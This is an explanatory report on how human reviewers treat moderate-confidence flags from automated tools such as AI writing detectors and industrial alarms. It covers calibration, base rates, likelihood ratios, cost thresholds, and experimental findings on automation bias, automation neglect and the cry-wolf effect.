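# How human reviewers treat moderate-confidence AI flags, and whether such flags work as safeguards

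## What a moderate-confidence flag is and what it tells a reviewer

Many organisations use software to *flag* cases that may need a closer look, such as a scan with a possible tumour, a payment that may be fraudulent, or an essay that a chatbot may have written. A *blocking flag* stops the decision until someone acts, while a *non-blocking flag* is shown to the reviewer but doesn't hold up the decision. When a tool is nearly always right, a reviewer can reasonably accept most of its flags. Scores in the *moderate band* are high enough for the tool to show a flag but too low for anyone to assume it is probably right. The reviewer then has to weigh the flag against whatever else they know, and any protection it gives depends on how well they do that.

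In September 2025, a high school teacher in Maryland ran 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz's writing assignment through an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. The detector gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) reports that Ostovitz denied using AI in a message on the school's online platform and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher did not reply and docked her grade. In mid-November, her mother met the teacher, who said the message had gone unseen. According to her mother, the teacher no longer believed after the meeting that Ostovitz had used AI.

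The teacher had other evidence besides the score. The assignment included a description of the music Ostovitz listens to, she was available to answer questions about it, and her denial was in the platform's inbox. It is unknown why the teacher gave more weight to the 30.76% score, since the school district declined to make the teacher available to NPR. The district said it advises staff not to rely on such tools.

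John Grady, who teaches literature near Cleveland, uses a detector differently. He runs every essay through GPTZero, a commercial product, and looks further only when it shows more than a 50% likelihood of AI use. He then checks the revision history to see how long the pupil spent writing and how many edits they made. If there is little sign of work, he asks the pupil about it. He estimates that about three quarters of those who did use AI admit it.

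The revision history is *independent evidence*, meaning information about the case that the reviewer has and the tool did not use. The detector was given only the finished text. *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, from Turnitin, the other large seller of detectors to schools, similarly advises teachers to balance the score against their personal knowledge of the student and the work. A teacher's memory of how the student wrote last month is independent of the detector, but a feeling that this essay sounds stilted is at most partly independent, because it comes from the same sentences that the detector scored.

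### Two thresholds on one score

Most flags are based on a single score for each case, and somebody has to choose the thresholds for showing them. When there are two thresholds, cases that score above the upper one get a high-confidence flag. Cases that score between the two get a moderate-confidence flag, usually with a weaker label or a paler colour. Cases below the lower threshold get no flag.

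Reducing the lower threshold flags more real problems but also produces many more false flags. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, the company found more false positives at scores below 20%, so its reports now show only an asterisk for scores from 1% to 19%, with no figure or highlighted text. Teachers see the number for scores of 20% and above. GPTZero uses words for its bands instead, labelling its result for each document "highly confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain".

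Some real problems will fall below the lower threshold and go unflagged. A reviewer who knows that the tool has checked every case will take the lack of a flag as mild reassurance, which is usually fair but will be misplaced in those cases.

### Why a displayed 60% need not mean 60%

A tool has good *calibration* when its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Only then does the "60%" a reviewer sees beside a case have its natural meaning, that sixty of every hundred cases with this score are real. In *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, a post for GPTZero, Adam describes the ideal as a detector that is right 79% of the time on documents that score around 79%. He concedes that perfect calibration is "nearly impossible".

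Sometimes the number is a proportion of the text rather than a probability. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the qualifying prose in a document that its model judges likely to be AI-generated. A score of 60% doesn't show how sure the model is about any of that prose, and it has no direct bearing on whether the student broke a rule. Adam points out that his own company's scores were once ambiguous in the same way, since 50% could have meant an even chance that the document was AI-generated or that half of it was. GPTZero now reports a class (AI, mixed or human) and its confidence in that class. So two teachers who both see "60% AI" may have quite different information.

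A score that is a true probability for one set of documents can also be wrong for another. Suppose a company calibrates its detector on a test collection in which half the documents are AI-written. Of 100 documents that score about 60%, 60 are AI-written and 40 are human-written. A school then uses the same detector on a class in which only one essay in ten is AI-written. The class has nine human essays for every AI essay, where the test collection had one, so for every 60 AI essays with this score there are now 360 human ones instead of 40. Only 60 of those 420 essays, about 14%, are AI-written.

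Vendors' labels for their confidence bands can mislead in the same way. GPTZero reports an error rate below 2% when it is highly confident, around 10% when moderately confident and 14% or more when uncertain. A "moderately confident" result would then be right about nine times in ten, which is higher than moderate confidence as this report uses the term. But these rates are the vendor's averages, and they depend on which documents it included. Adam notes that error rates shift with a text's tone, length and grammar. In a school where few pupils use AI, most of the essays given the same label could be honest.

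### Ten thousand cases

In an invented example, a tool scores 10,000 cases, of which 200 really have the problem, so the *base rate*, the share of all cases with the problem, is 2%. Two thresholds divide the cases as follows.

| Group | Cases | Real problems | Share of the group that is real | Share of all real problems | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 100 | 80 | 80% | 40% | 196 |
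| Moderate band | 900 | 90 | 10% | 45% | 5.4 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 15% | 0.16 |

For the two flagged bands, the share of flags that are correct is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, treat PPV as the quantity that matters most for behaviour, because people who work with an alarm can learn it by seeing how often the alarm turns out to be right. They can't learn the tool's hit rate this way, because nobody shows them the problems it missed.

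The moderate band holds 90 of the 200 real problems, more than the high band does. If the organisation showed only the high band, the number of real problems flagged would fall from 170 to 80. But the moderate band's PPV is 10%, so a reviewer who works through it will meet nine false flags for each real one and could reasonably conclude that the tool is useless. Much of the trouble with moderate flags comes from this conflict between the organisation's interest and the reviewer's experience.

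The *likelihood ratio* combines the two views by measuring how many times more often a signal appears in cases with the problem than in cases without it. A moderate score appears in 90 of the 200 cases with the problem (45%) and 810 of the 9,800 without it (8.3%), so the ratio is about 5.4. The flag should raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a problem from 2% to 10%, which is a real change even though the case is still probably fine. A reviewer with other evidence can apply the same ratio to their own starting odds.

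Some medical tests work like this. *Ruling In and Ruling Out Sepsis Using Likelihood Ratios* examines a laboratory test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The test's scores fall into four bands. The paper reports a median positive likelihood ratio of 3.26 for the second-highest band, so a result there makes sepsis more likely, but only the top band's ratio is large enough to rule sepsis in.

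The likelihood ratio carries over to a new setting as long as the cases there are of the same kind, but the PPV changes with the base rate. The PPV of the invented tool's moderate band would rise to about 38% where 10% of cases have the problem, and drop below 3% where 0.5% do. Manzey and colleagues point out that even an alarm with a high hit rate and few false alarms can have a very low PPV if the problem it detects is rare. Fraud, cancer and serious child abuse are all rare among the cases that tools screen for them, so we should expect moderate bands full of false flags even from good tools.

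### Acting, ignoring and checking

What should a reviewer do with a flag that is right one time in ten? Suppose for a moment that there is no way to find out more, and that the only options are to act on the flag or to let the case pass. Acting on a false flag has some cost, *F*: an honest pupil loses marks, or a healthy patient has an operation. Letting a real problem pass has another cost, *M*, for a miss. If a share *p* of the flagged cases is real, then acting on all of them costs (1 − *p*) × *F* per case on average, and letting them all pass costs *p* × *M*. Acting is the cheaper course when

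*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The reviewer should act when the PPV exceeds the harm of a false action divided by the combined harm of a false action and a miss. The rule generously assumes that a correct action has no downside and prevents all of the harm, but it gives a clear benchmark. With a PPV of 10%, acting makes sense only if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false action. With the high band's 80%, acting makes sense if a miss does more than a quarter as much harm.

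Whether nine to one is a high ratio depends on the action. A missed fraud may well be nine times worse than an unnecessary phone call to a cardholder about a large payment. Punishing a pupil is different, and Turnitin told NPR that avoiding false accusations is more important than catching all AI writing. If a false accusation is the worse error, the threshold for punishment lies above 50%. If Ostovitz's 30.76% were a perfectly calibrated probability, docking her grade on the score alone would make sense only if letting an AI-written assignment through were more than 2.25 times as bad as punishing an honest pupil, and few teachers would defend that ratio.

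A reviewer who follows the rule strictly treats every flag in a band the same way. Manzey and colleagues describe the rational operator as one who responds to all alarms or ignores them all, depending on whether the PPV is above or below a criterion set by costs and benefits. If a miss is less than nine times as harmful as a false action, the rational reviewer in the invented example ignores all 900 moderate-confidence flags, including the 90 that mark real problems.

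A *cross-check*, which means looking at other data to see whether a flag is right before acting on it, changes this. To measure its value, suppose a false action carries a loss of 1 unit and a miss a loss of 5. The threshold for acting is then 1/6, or about 17%, and the moderate band is below that. Suppose also that a check adds a loss of 0.3 units and, for now, that it always gives the right answer. The total losses for each group are as follows:

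| Group | Let all pass | Act on all | Check all, then act on the real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band (100 cases) | 400 | 20 | 30 |
| Moderate band (900 cases) | 450 | 810 | 270 |
| Unflagged (9,000 cases) | 150 | 8,970 | 2,700 |

The best policy is to act at once on high-band flags, check every moderate-band flag, and do nothing about unflagged cases. Acting on every moderate-band flag is the worst policy for that group, but the flags still justify a check. Reviewers can use them to spend their limited time on 900 cases in which one check in ten finds something, rather than on 9,000 in which one in 300 would.

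A perfect check is worthwhile whenever the loss from checking is smaller than both the expected loss from ignoring the flag, *p* × *M*, and the expected loss from acting on it, (1 − *p*) × *F*. Checking is most valuable when the PPV is at the threshold for acting, where those two expected losses are equal. Manzey and colleagues predicted that the students in their experiments would check most often at a PPV of 50%, where uncertainty about the alarm is greatest. The threshold for acting is also 50% only if a miss and a false action are equally bad. When a miss is much worse, as in most safety work, checking is most valuable at a PPV well below 50%, which is where moderate bands tend to lie.

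Real checks make mistakes. Suppose this one recognises 80% of the real problems and wrongly confirms 10% of the false flags. Of the 90 real problems in the moderate band, it now misses 18, which adds 90 units of loss. It also leads to 81 false actions, which add 81 units. With the 270 units for checking, the total loss is 441, compared with 450 for ignoring the whole band, so nearly all of the gain is gone. If the check were somewhat worse or slower, the organisation would be better off never showing the flags.

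The quality of the check therefore matters as much as the quality of the tool, and it depends on where the reviewer gets information. Ostovitz asked her teacher to try a second detector, which might have cleared her, but it would have analyzed the same text as the first and probably made some of the same mistakes. Half an hour with the revision history, or five minutes of conversation about the music, would have given the teacher information that wasn't in the text.

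### Too much weight and too little

The cost rule and the likelihood ratio give a standard for how much weight a flag deserves. People sometimes give a tool's output more weight than it deserves relative to other evidence, which is called *automation bias*, and sometimes less, which is called *automation neglect*.

Automation bias has the longer history. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the usual reference, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a study of 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the automated aid. That description matches the first study in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, which gives the details and shows that the group had already been using the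 term "automation bias" for some years.

The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and gauges, and they pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended the response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

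The group's names for these two kinds of failure are still used. An *omission error* is a failure to act because no flag appeared, and a *commission error* is acting on a wrong flag. If the teacher's later view is correct, docking Ostovitz's grade was a commission error.

Retellings of Skitka's report tend to leave out two further results. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid was usually right and caught things they would have missed. The students also underrated the aid, estimating on average that its recommendations were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. An inflated opinion of the aid therefore doesn't explain why they followed its bad advice when accurate instruments were on the same screen. An aid that is right 94% of the time would fall in anyone's high-confidence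 band, so we can learn very little from the experiment that made automation bias famous about how people treat a flag that is right one time in ten.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines automation bias more broadly than earlier writers did, as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about effort matters for moderate flags because the case for showing them depends on people being willing to check.

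*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which the user never consults contrary evidence that is readily available, from a strong form, in which the user knows of the evidence and follows the tool anyway. A teacher who has not opened a pupil's message shows at most the weak form. Such a reviewer needs a reason to look, but one who has looked and still defers to the machine needs to better understand how reliable the score is.

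A reviewer who sees a correct flag and dismisses it shows automation neglect, a failure that neither of Skitka's two errors covers and that has had less attention. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and describe over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite forms of miscalibrated trust. They add that researchers still do not fully understand why these extremes are so common. The best-known evidence for neglect comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also finds automation neglect. Pranav Rajpurkar,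 who co-wrote the radiology study, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI suggestions and sometimes discount valid findings.

Agarwal and colleagues identified another mistake, *dependence neglect*, which is treating the tool's score and one's own impression as separate evidence when both rest on the same material. A teacher who finds an essay stilted and then takes a moderate score as independent confirmation has counted much of the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this correlation neglect. It proves that an informative signal never makes decisions worse on average for someone who combines evidence correctly, but that under some conditions it does for someone who misjudges the overlap.

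The last term, and the oldest in alarm research, is the *cry-wolf effect*, the habit of ignoring alerts, or responding to them late, after many false ones. Reviewers seem likely to develop this habit in a band where nine flags out of ten are false, but a low response rate does not prove that they have made a mistake. If they have no way to check flags, and a miss does less harm than acting on nine false ones, then under the cost rule they should ignore every moderate flag in the invented example. Ignoring flags is a failure when reviewers skipped an easy and reliable check, or when what they missed was much worse than nine false alarms.

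## How people respond to graded warnings, with and without a means of checking

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin ran a series of experiments on what people do with doubtful flags when they can check them and when they can't. Student participants operated a simulated chemical plant, where containers of the finished product passed a control station at about six a minute. An alarm system showed a green light for each container it classified as sound and a red light for each one it classified as faulty. The student then had about five seconds to click a button and send the container for repair. At the same time, the student worked through subtraction problems, presented as orders for chemicals. Both tasks affected the student's pay.

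The alarm system was not AI, and the researchers decided in advance how often it would be wrong, so they knew the exact PPV of every light. The students knew it too, because they practised on 100 containers with a buzzer that sounded after each mistake, and then saw the true figures. People who review fraud alerts or school essays rarely have such good information. The sessions were short, with test blocks of 13 to 20 minutes, and the display was very simple, so we shouldn't assume the exact percentages apply in a hospital or a bank. The differences between groups are more informative, because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

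### Acting on alarms and leaving warnings

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a *likelihood alarm system* has at least one level in between to show how likely a problem is. The simplest version has a green light, a yellow warning for moderate likelihood and a red alarm for high likelihood.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) gave each of 44 students one of three systems. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and every system flagged 68. The two-stage system showed the same red alarm for all 68, and 43% of those alarms were correct. The three-stage system divided them into 16 alarms, of which 88% were correct, and 52 warnings, of which 29% were correct.

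Students with the two-stage system acted on 38 of their 68 alarms. Students with the three-stage system acted on all 16 alarms but only 12 of the 52 warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with the same simulation, in which participants acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings. In both experiments, people distinguished strong flags from weak ones and gave the weak ones less weight.

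About 14 of the 16 alarms were correct (a PPV of 88%), as were about 15 of the 52 warnings (a PPV of 29%). Slightly more than half of the 29 real faults that the system flagged were therefore among the warnings, which the students mostly ignored. The students had only the colour to go on, so their 12 repairs were in effect a random pick from the 52 warnings. They would have fixed three or four of the 15 faults and left the rest unrepaired.

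Under the experiment's scoring rules, ignoring the warnings was still the better choice. Every wrong decision lost two points, whether it was a missed fault or a needless repair. Acting on all 52 warnings would have meant 37 needless repairs and a loss of 74 points, while ignoring them all would have meant 15 missed faults and a loss of 30. Acting on them all would be better only if the penalty for a missed fault were more than about 2.5 times the penalty for a needless repair (37 divided by 15). In a real plant, a missed fault easily costs that many times as much as a needless repair, so the same behaviour would be a serious failure. The experiment can't show whether the students would have acted differently under different penalties.

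The students acted on a quarter of the warnings, which was not the best policy under any set of penalties, because the rule for weighing penalties treats every warning in a band alike. With equal penalties, their 12 repairs led to about 20 errors among the warnings, compared with 15 if they had ignored them all.

The third system in the experiment had four stages and split the 52 warnings into 18 amber ones with a PPV of 50% and 34 yellow ones with a PPV of 18%. Students acted on all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 yellow ones. The table combines these response rates with the PPVs to estimate what happened to the flagged containers, assuming students picked at random among lights of the same colour. The figures are rounded.

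| System | Lights acted on (of 68) | Faults repaired | Needless repairs | Flagged faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 38 | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| Three-stage | 28 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| Four-stage | 29 | 20 | 9 | 9 |

The students' actual results were consistent with this. They made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. Most of this improvement came from fewer needless repairs, which both graded systems reduced compared with the two-stage system. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, which they call the more safety-relevant errors. With about 15 students per system, the experiment may have been too small to detect a fall of three or four misses.

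### Hiding the weakest flags

The students responded to yellow warnings in the four-stage system so rarely that they may have treated the four lights as two, with amber much like red and yellow like green, a possibility Wiczorek and colleagues raised themselves. If so, the improvement came from the students using a stricter threshold, and an ordinary on-off alarm that went off less often could have had the same benefit.

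The Berlin laboratory later tested the idea on 60 more students. It compared the same three kinds of system with a fourth, a stricter on-off alarm with its threshold at the line between amber and yellow. This alarm had a PPV of 69%.

Students who used the stricter alarm missed the fewest faults, even though it flagged only about 23 of the 30 faults and the other systems flagged 29. They acted on practically every alarm, so they missed only the seven or so faults that it had not flagged. Students with the other systems could have repaired nearly every fault, but they typically missed more than seven by ignoring lights. The three-stage system, which is the closest to a display with one high and one moderate band, had the worst average rank for misses, although it did not differ significantly from the four-stage system or the ordinary on-off alarm.

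In the four-stage group, 10 of the 14 students ignored nearly all the yellow warnings and 7 acted on nearly all the amber ones, so the suspicion about two lights was largely right.

This is direct evidence against showing weak flags to people who can't check them and are free to decide how to respond. The result depends on that freedom, though. A rule requiring the students to repair every flagged container would have left one missed fault in 100 instead of seven, but led to about 39 needless repairs instead of 11. Manzey and colleagues recommend such a rule for aircraft and power plants, where misses are far worse than false alarms, if operators can't check the alarms. Airline pilots already work this way with the system that warns them of an imminent collision.

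### Matching the odds, or all or nothing

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with the simulated plant, with 256 participants in total, to find out how behaviour changes with the PPV. In every group, the alarm went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones, which gave it a likelihood ratio of 2. The base rate of faulty containers varied between groups, from 5% to 81%, so the PPV of an alarm was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

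Fifty-six students took part in the experiment without any means of checking. Those whose alarms had a PPV of 10% were acting on about 16% of the alarms by the second half of the session. Those whose alarms had a PPV of 70% or 90% acted on nearly all of them.

Alarm researchers distinguish two responses to uncertain alarms. In *probability matching*, a person acts on a share of the alarms roughly equal to the PPV, so someone who knows that 30% of alarms are real acts on about 30% of them. In an all-or-none response, the person acts on at least 90% of alarms or ignores at least 90%. Matching leads to more mistakes than always making the choice that is more likely to be right. If the PPV is 30%, someone who acts on a random 30% of alarms will be right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while someone who ignores all of them will be right 70% of the time.

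The table shows how many students responded in each way during the second half of the session, worked out from the counts and tests that Manzey and colleagues report.

| PPV of alarms | Ignored at least 90% | Mixed response | Acted on at least 90% | Average share acted on by mixed responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
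| 90% | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

In the group with a PPV of 30%, five of the 11 students ignored nearly every alarm, one acted on nearly every alarm, and the other five acted on almost half (47%). The group's overall response rate of about 30% is therefore misleading as evidence of matching. Manzey and colleagues note that the response rate of the five who acted on almost half did not differ significantly from the PPV, but a test on five people can't show much, and their rate was well above 30%. The students who mixed their responses generally acted too often for true matching.

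An organisation could make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose a fraud department finds that its staff act on 30% of moderate flags. They might all be choosing carefully among the flags, or a few might act on every flag while their colleagues ignore them all. In the second case, what happens to a customer depends mainly on which employee reviews the flag.

The first column shows the cry-wolf effect. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, including four students whose alarms were right half the time. Those four had a reasonable strategy, because with a PPV of 50% and equal penalties, acting on alarms earned no more points than ignoring them and left less time for the subtraction problems.

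Another 16 students in these groups acted on some alarms but not others. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm went off and settled on a compromise. That seems plausible, but the researchers did not ask the students for their reasons.

The students trusted the green light much more readily. In the three groups with the lowest base rates, every student let nearly all the containers with a green light pass. In one of these groups, a third of all containers were faulty, as were about one in seven of those with a green light.

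### What changes when people can check

Next, 80 students did the same job with an added button that opened a heat image of the container. The image always gave the right answer. A full check took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't work on the subtraction problems.

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. In every group with a PPV of 70% or less, students responded to alarms most often by checking. No one in the two groups with the worst alarms ignored 90% of them, and only two of the 32 students in those groups ignored more than half. The students also ignored fewer alarms as the session went on, whereas we would expect them to ignore more if repeated false alarms had worn them down.

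The prediction that students would check most often at a PPV of 50% held only for the upper half of the range. At a PPV of 90%, their most common response was to act at once. But they checked about as often at a PPV of 10% as at 50%, even though at 10% they found nothing wrong in nine checks out of ten.

Students with less reliable alarms made more correct decisions about them, getting 98% right at a PPV of 10% and 95% at 30%, compared with 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%. Students with more reliable alarms trusted them enough to skip the check, and so they repaired some sound containers.

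This checking took time. In the three groups with a PPV of 50% or less, students completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with about 75 in the equivalent groups of the experiment without checks. Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking".

A rough calculation from the payoffs suggests that the students checked too much only when the PPV was very low, and were right to check in the middle of the range. The 14 orders lost to checking were worth 1.5 points each, or about 21 points. Each corrected decision gained four points, because a right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. At a PPV of 10%, students saw about 42 alarms per 100 containers, and ignoring them all would have been right about 90% of the time. Checking raised that to 98%, which meant three or four more correct decisions and a gain of about 13 points, less than the lost orders were worth.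 At a PPV of 30%, they saw about 47 alarms, and checking raised the share of right decisions from 70% to 95%. That gained about 47 points, more than twice the loss. The calculation compares two separate experiments and uses an average for the lost orders, so it should be read with caution.

The students did not seem to base their choices on the payoffs, though. Ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 10% and acting on one with a PPV of 90% carry the same 10% risk of a mistake, and both mistakes had the same penalty. Most students accepted the risk of a needless repair but not the risk of a miss. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses feel more dangerous than the points implied, or that people may find it more tolerable to be wrong when they follow a machine than when they overrule it.

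Some evidence suggests that perceived risk affects how often people check an alarm system. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*, Wiczorek and Meyer varied the kind of mistake the system tended to make and how risky the situation seemed. When the risk seemed high, people whose system was prone to false alarms re-checked more often, after both alarms and non-alarms.

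This is encouraging for moderate flags, because a person with a quick and reliable check will often use it even when most flags are false. But the heat image was a better check than most reviewers ever have. It took seconds and settled the question completely, and Manzey and colleagues say they don't know how much uncertainty a check must remove before people behave this way. A fraud analyst who phones a cardholder and gets no answer has spent the time and learned almost nothing, and after a few days of this may be less inclined to call.

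### A slower check and a heavier workload

Manzey and colleagues then made checking more laborious. Another 60 students had to look up a container's pressure as well as its temperature, which lengthened a check from about 8 seconds to 14. Checking declined a little overall, but the pattern stayed much the same, and checking remained the most common response at every PPV up to 70%. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The students cut back more on checking green lights, which those in the previous experiment had sometimes done.

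This result is compatible with the annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which people corrected fewer AI mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Effort changed behaviour in the same direction in both, although the annotation experiment might lead us to expect a larger drop here. Six more seconds is a small burden, and a check that took an hour or required a request to another department could well have a different effect.

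Workload made more difference. In the last of the four experiments, 60 students could check their alarms but also had a third task, which was to replace the coolant in a set of tanks by opening and closing valves in the right order. The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each of the three experiments that allowed checks.

| PPV of alarms | Quick check | Slower check | Check with a third task to do |
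|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Check | Check | Act at once |
| 90% | Act at once | Act at once | Act at once |

The busier students stopped checking at both ends of the range. At a PPV of 70%, they mostly did what the alarm suggested. At 10%, they ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. The cry-wolf effect had returned even though the students could still check. They also trusted green lights more. Those with a base rate of 18%, where 7% of green lights were wrong, checked about 9% of green lights, down from about 40% in the experiment with the quick check.

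Manzey and colleagues point out that the heavier workload made the students' choices more rational in some ways. The students kept checking alarms with a PPV of 30% or 50%, where a check was most likely to be worth the time, and stopped checking those at 10%, which had probably been losing them points. Dropping those checks would be wrong in most safety work, because a miss usually does much more harm than a false action and many flags have a PPV of about 10% or less.

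It's hard to say how far this applies outside the laboratory. The students had one extra task for 15 minutes and knew it would soon end. Reviewers may work through the same queue for months, with a manager watching how many cases they close. I would be surprised if reviewers checked more weak flags than the students did, but results from the simulated plant can't settle that.

### Graded warnings together with a check

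In the invented example of 10,000 cases, the best policy was to act at once on high-confidence flags and check the moderate ones. A three-stage alarm with a check button lets people do this, and another Berlin experiment tested one. Sixty participants used either an on-off alarm or a three-stage system, and half of each group could check the containers. Checking improved decisions about the containers with both systems. It also made participants with the on-off alarm do worse at the chemical orders, but not those with the three-stage system. Participants who had both graded warnings and a check got the best results of the four groups.

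The advantage may be fragile. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two further studies of graded alarms combined with a means of checking. The mix of alarms and warnings made no difference to performance, and the graded system lost its advantage over an on-off alarm when checks became more costly. This is puzzling, because a display that shows which flags most need a check ought to be especially useful when people can't check them all. Perhaps people stop checking the warnings when checks become more costly, and so lose the intended benefit of the extra colour.

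### When the hard cases are hard for everyone

In the Berlin experiments, the heat image was equally clear for doubtful and obvious containers. But reviewers often have to check a flag using the same material the tool analyzed, so a case that is borderline for the tool may be borderline for them too.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments, each with twelve student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying. They also watched a small display of other aircraft and had to click on any that was going to come too close. An alert helped them, but they could always see the traffic for themselves.

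In some sessions the alert had two levels. In others it had a third level between them, either an amber border or a voice saying "traffic traffic". About half of these middle alerts were correct. Wickens and Colcombe expected the extra level to help pilots divide their attention, so that only serious threats would make them look away quickly from the flying task.

Neither experiment showed a general benefit from the third alert level. In one, the pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with it. In the other, it made them less accurate at spotting conflicts when the flying task was difficult. It sped up their responses when the flying task was easy but slowed them down when it was hard. A likely reason is that the middle alert covered only aircraft on course to pass at three or four miles, on either side of the limit. These were the hardest to judge by eye, so the alert sent pilots to look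 at the display when looking helped them least.

The second experiment also used a lower alert threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss instead of equal numbers. The pilots were sometimes about a second slower to respond, a mild cry-wolf effect, but they were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes, and their tracking improved. The lower threshold helped these pilots, who could see the traffic, but the Berlin students, who could see only the light, did better with a higher one. Wickens and Colcombe say they can't fully explain the size of the pilots' improvement. They also warn against setting the threshold much lower, because their alerts still had a PPV of about 70%, and the PPV of alerts for rare events can fall well below 50%.

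Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, made a similar comparison with images of passengers' bags. Eighteen graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were in 30% of the images. A simulated aid labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". A graded version could also use "Warning" or "Possible safe", and the images with these two labels were harder to search. Each group of six students worked with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

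With the 90% aid, students did worse with graded advice than with simple advice, and worse on average than the aid would have done alone. At 70% and 80%, there was no significant difference. Zhou recommends graded advice for less reliable aids and simple advice for reliable ones. The results give little support for using graded advice with less reliable aids, and six students are too few to establish that simple advice is better with reliable ones. With the 90% aid, only 16 images in 100 had one of the in-between labels, so the drop in performance is surprisingly large and may be partly due to chance.

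Based on the frequencies Zhou gives, a "Warning" had a PPV of between 41% and 44% in all three groups, but it appeared on 29 images in 100 with the least reliable aid and 7 in 100 with the most reliable. The students who saw it most often told Zhou that they had little confidence in the aid and wanted more information from it, even if that meant taking longer.

A flag may also bias how people re-examine the evidence. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) used data from a task with an alarm system to fit a model of how people gather evidence before deciding. People needed less evidence to agree with the system than to disagree with it. This hardly matters when a heat image settles the question at a glance, but when a bag or an essay could be judged either way, even a weak flag may be enough to tip the reviewer towards agreeing with it.

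## How reviewers combine the score with their own evidence

The Berlin students had either only the alarm or a check that gave a definite answer. Most reviewers are in between. A radiologist, for example, has to combine a tool's score with what she saw on the X-ray, which makes a problem more or less likely but doesn't prove it.

Three recent experiments, with radiologists, fact-checkers and pathologists, measured how people combine a score with their own evidence. The radiology experiment also includes a formula that distinguishes giving a score the wrong weight from counting the same evidence twice.

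### The updating formula

The formula works with odds instead of probabilities. A 20% chance of a problem is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A reviewer who sees a flag should multiply her odds by the flag's likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and a weight on each term then shows how much the reviewer made of it. Agarwal and colleagues, who adapted the idea from the economist David Grether, write it like this:

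log posterior odds = *b* × log-likelihood ratio of the AI signal + *d* × log-odds from one's own signal

The posterior odds are the reviewer's final odds. Her own log-odds are her estimate without the tool, and they already include the base rate.

A reviewer who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. If *d* is 1, she moves less than the flag warrants when *b* is below 1, ignores the flag when *b* is 0, and moves too far when *b* is above 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as *b* smaller than *d*, and automation bias as *b* larger than *d*. They compare the two weights because a reviewer who discounts both sources equally favours neither.

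The formula also needs the right likelihood ratio, which is harder to know than it looks. The usual ratio is how much more often the flag appears in cases that have the problem than in cases that don't, across all cases. But the reviewer has already looked at this case, so she needs the ratio among cases that look like this one to her. If the tool reacts to the same features she noticed, that narrower ratio can be much smaller. Dependence neglect is using the general ratio when the narrower one is correct.

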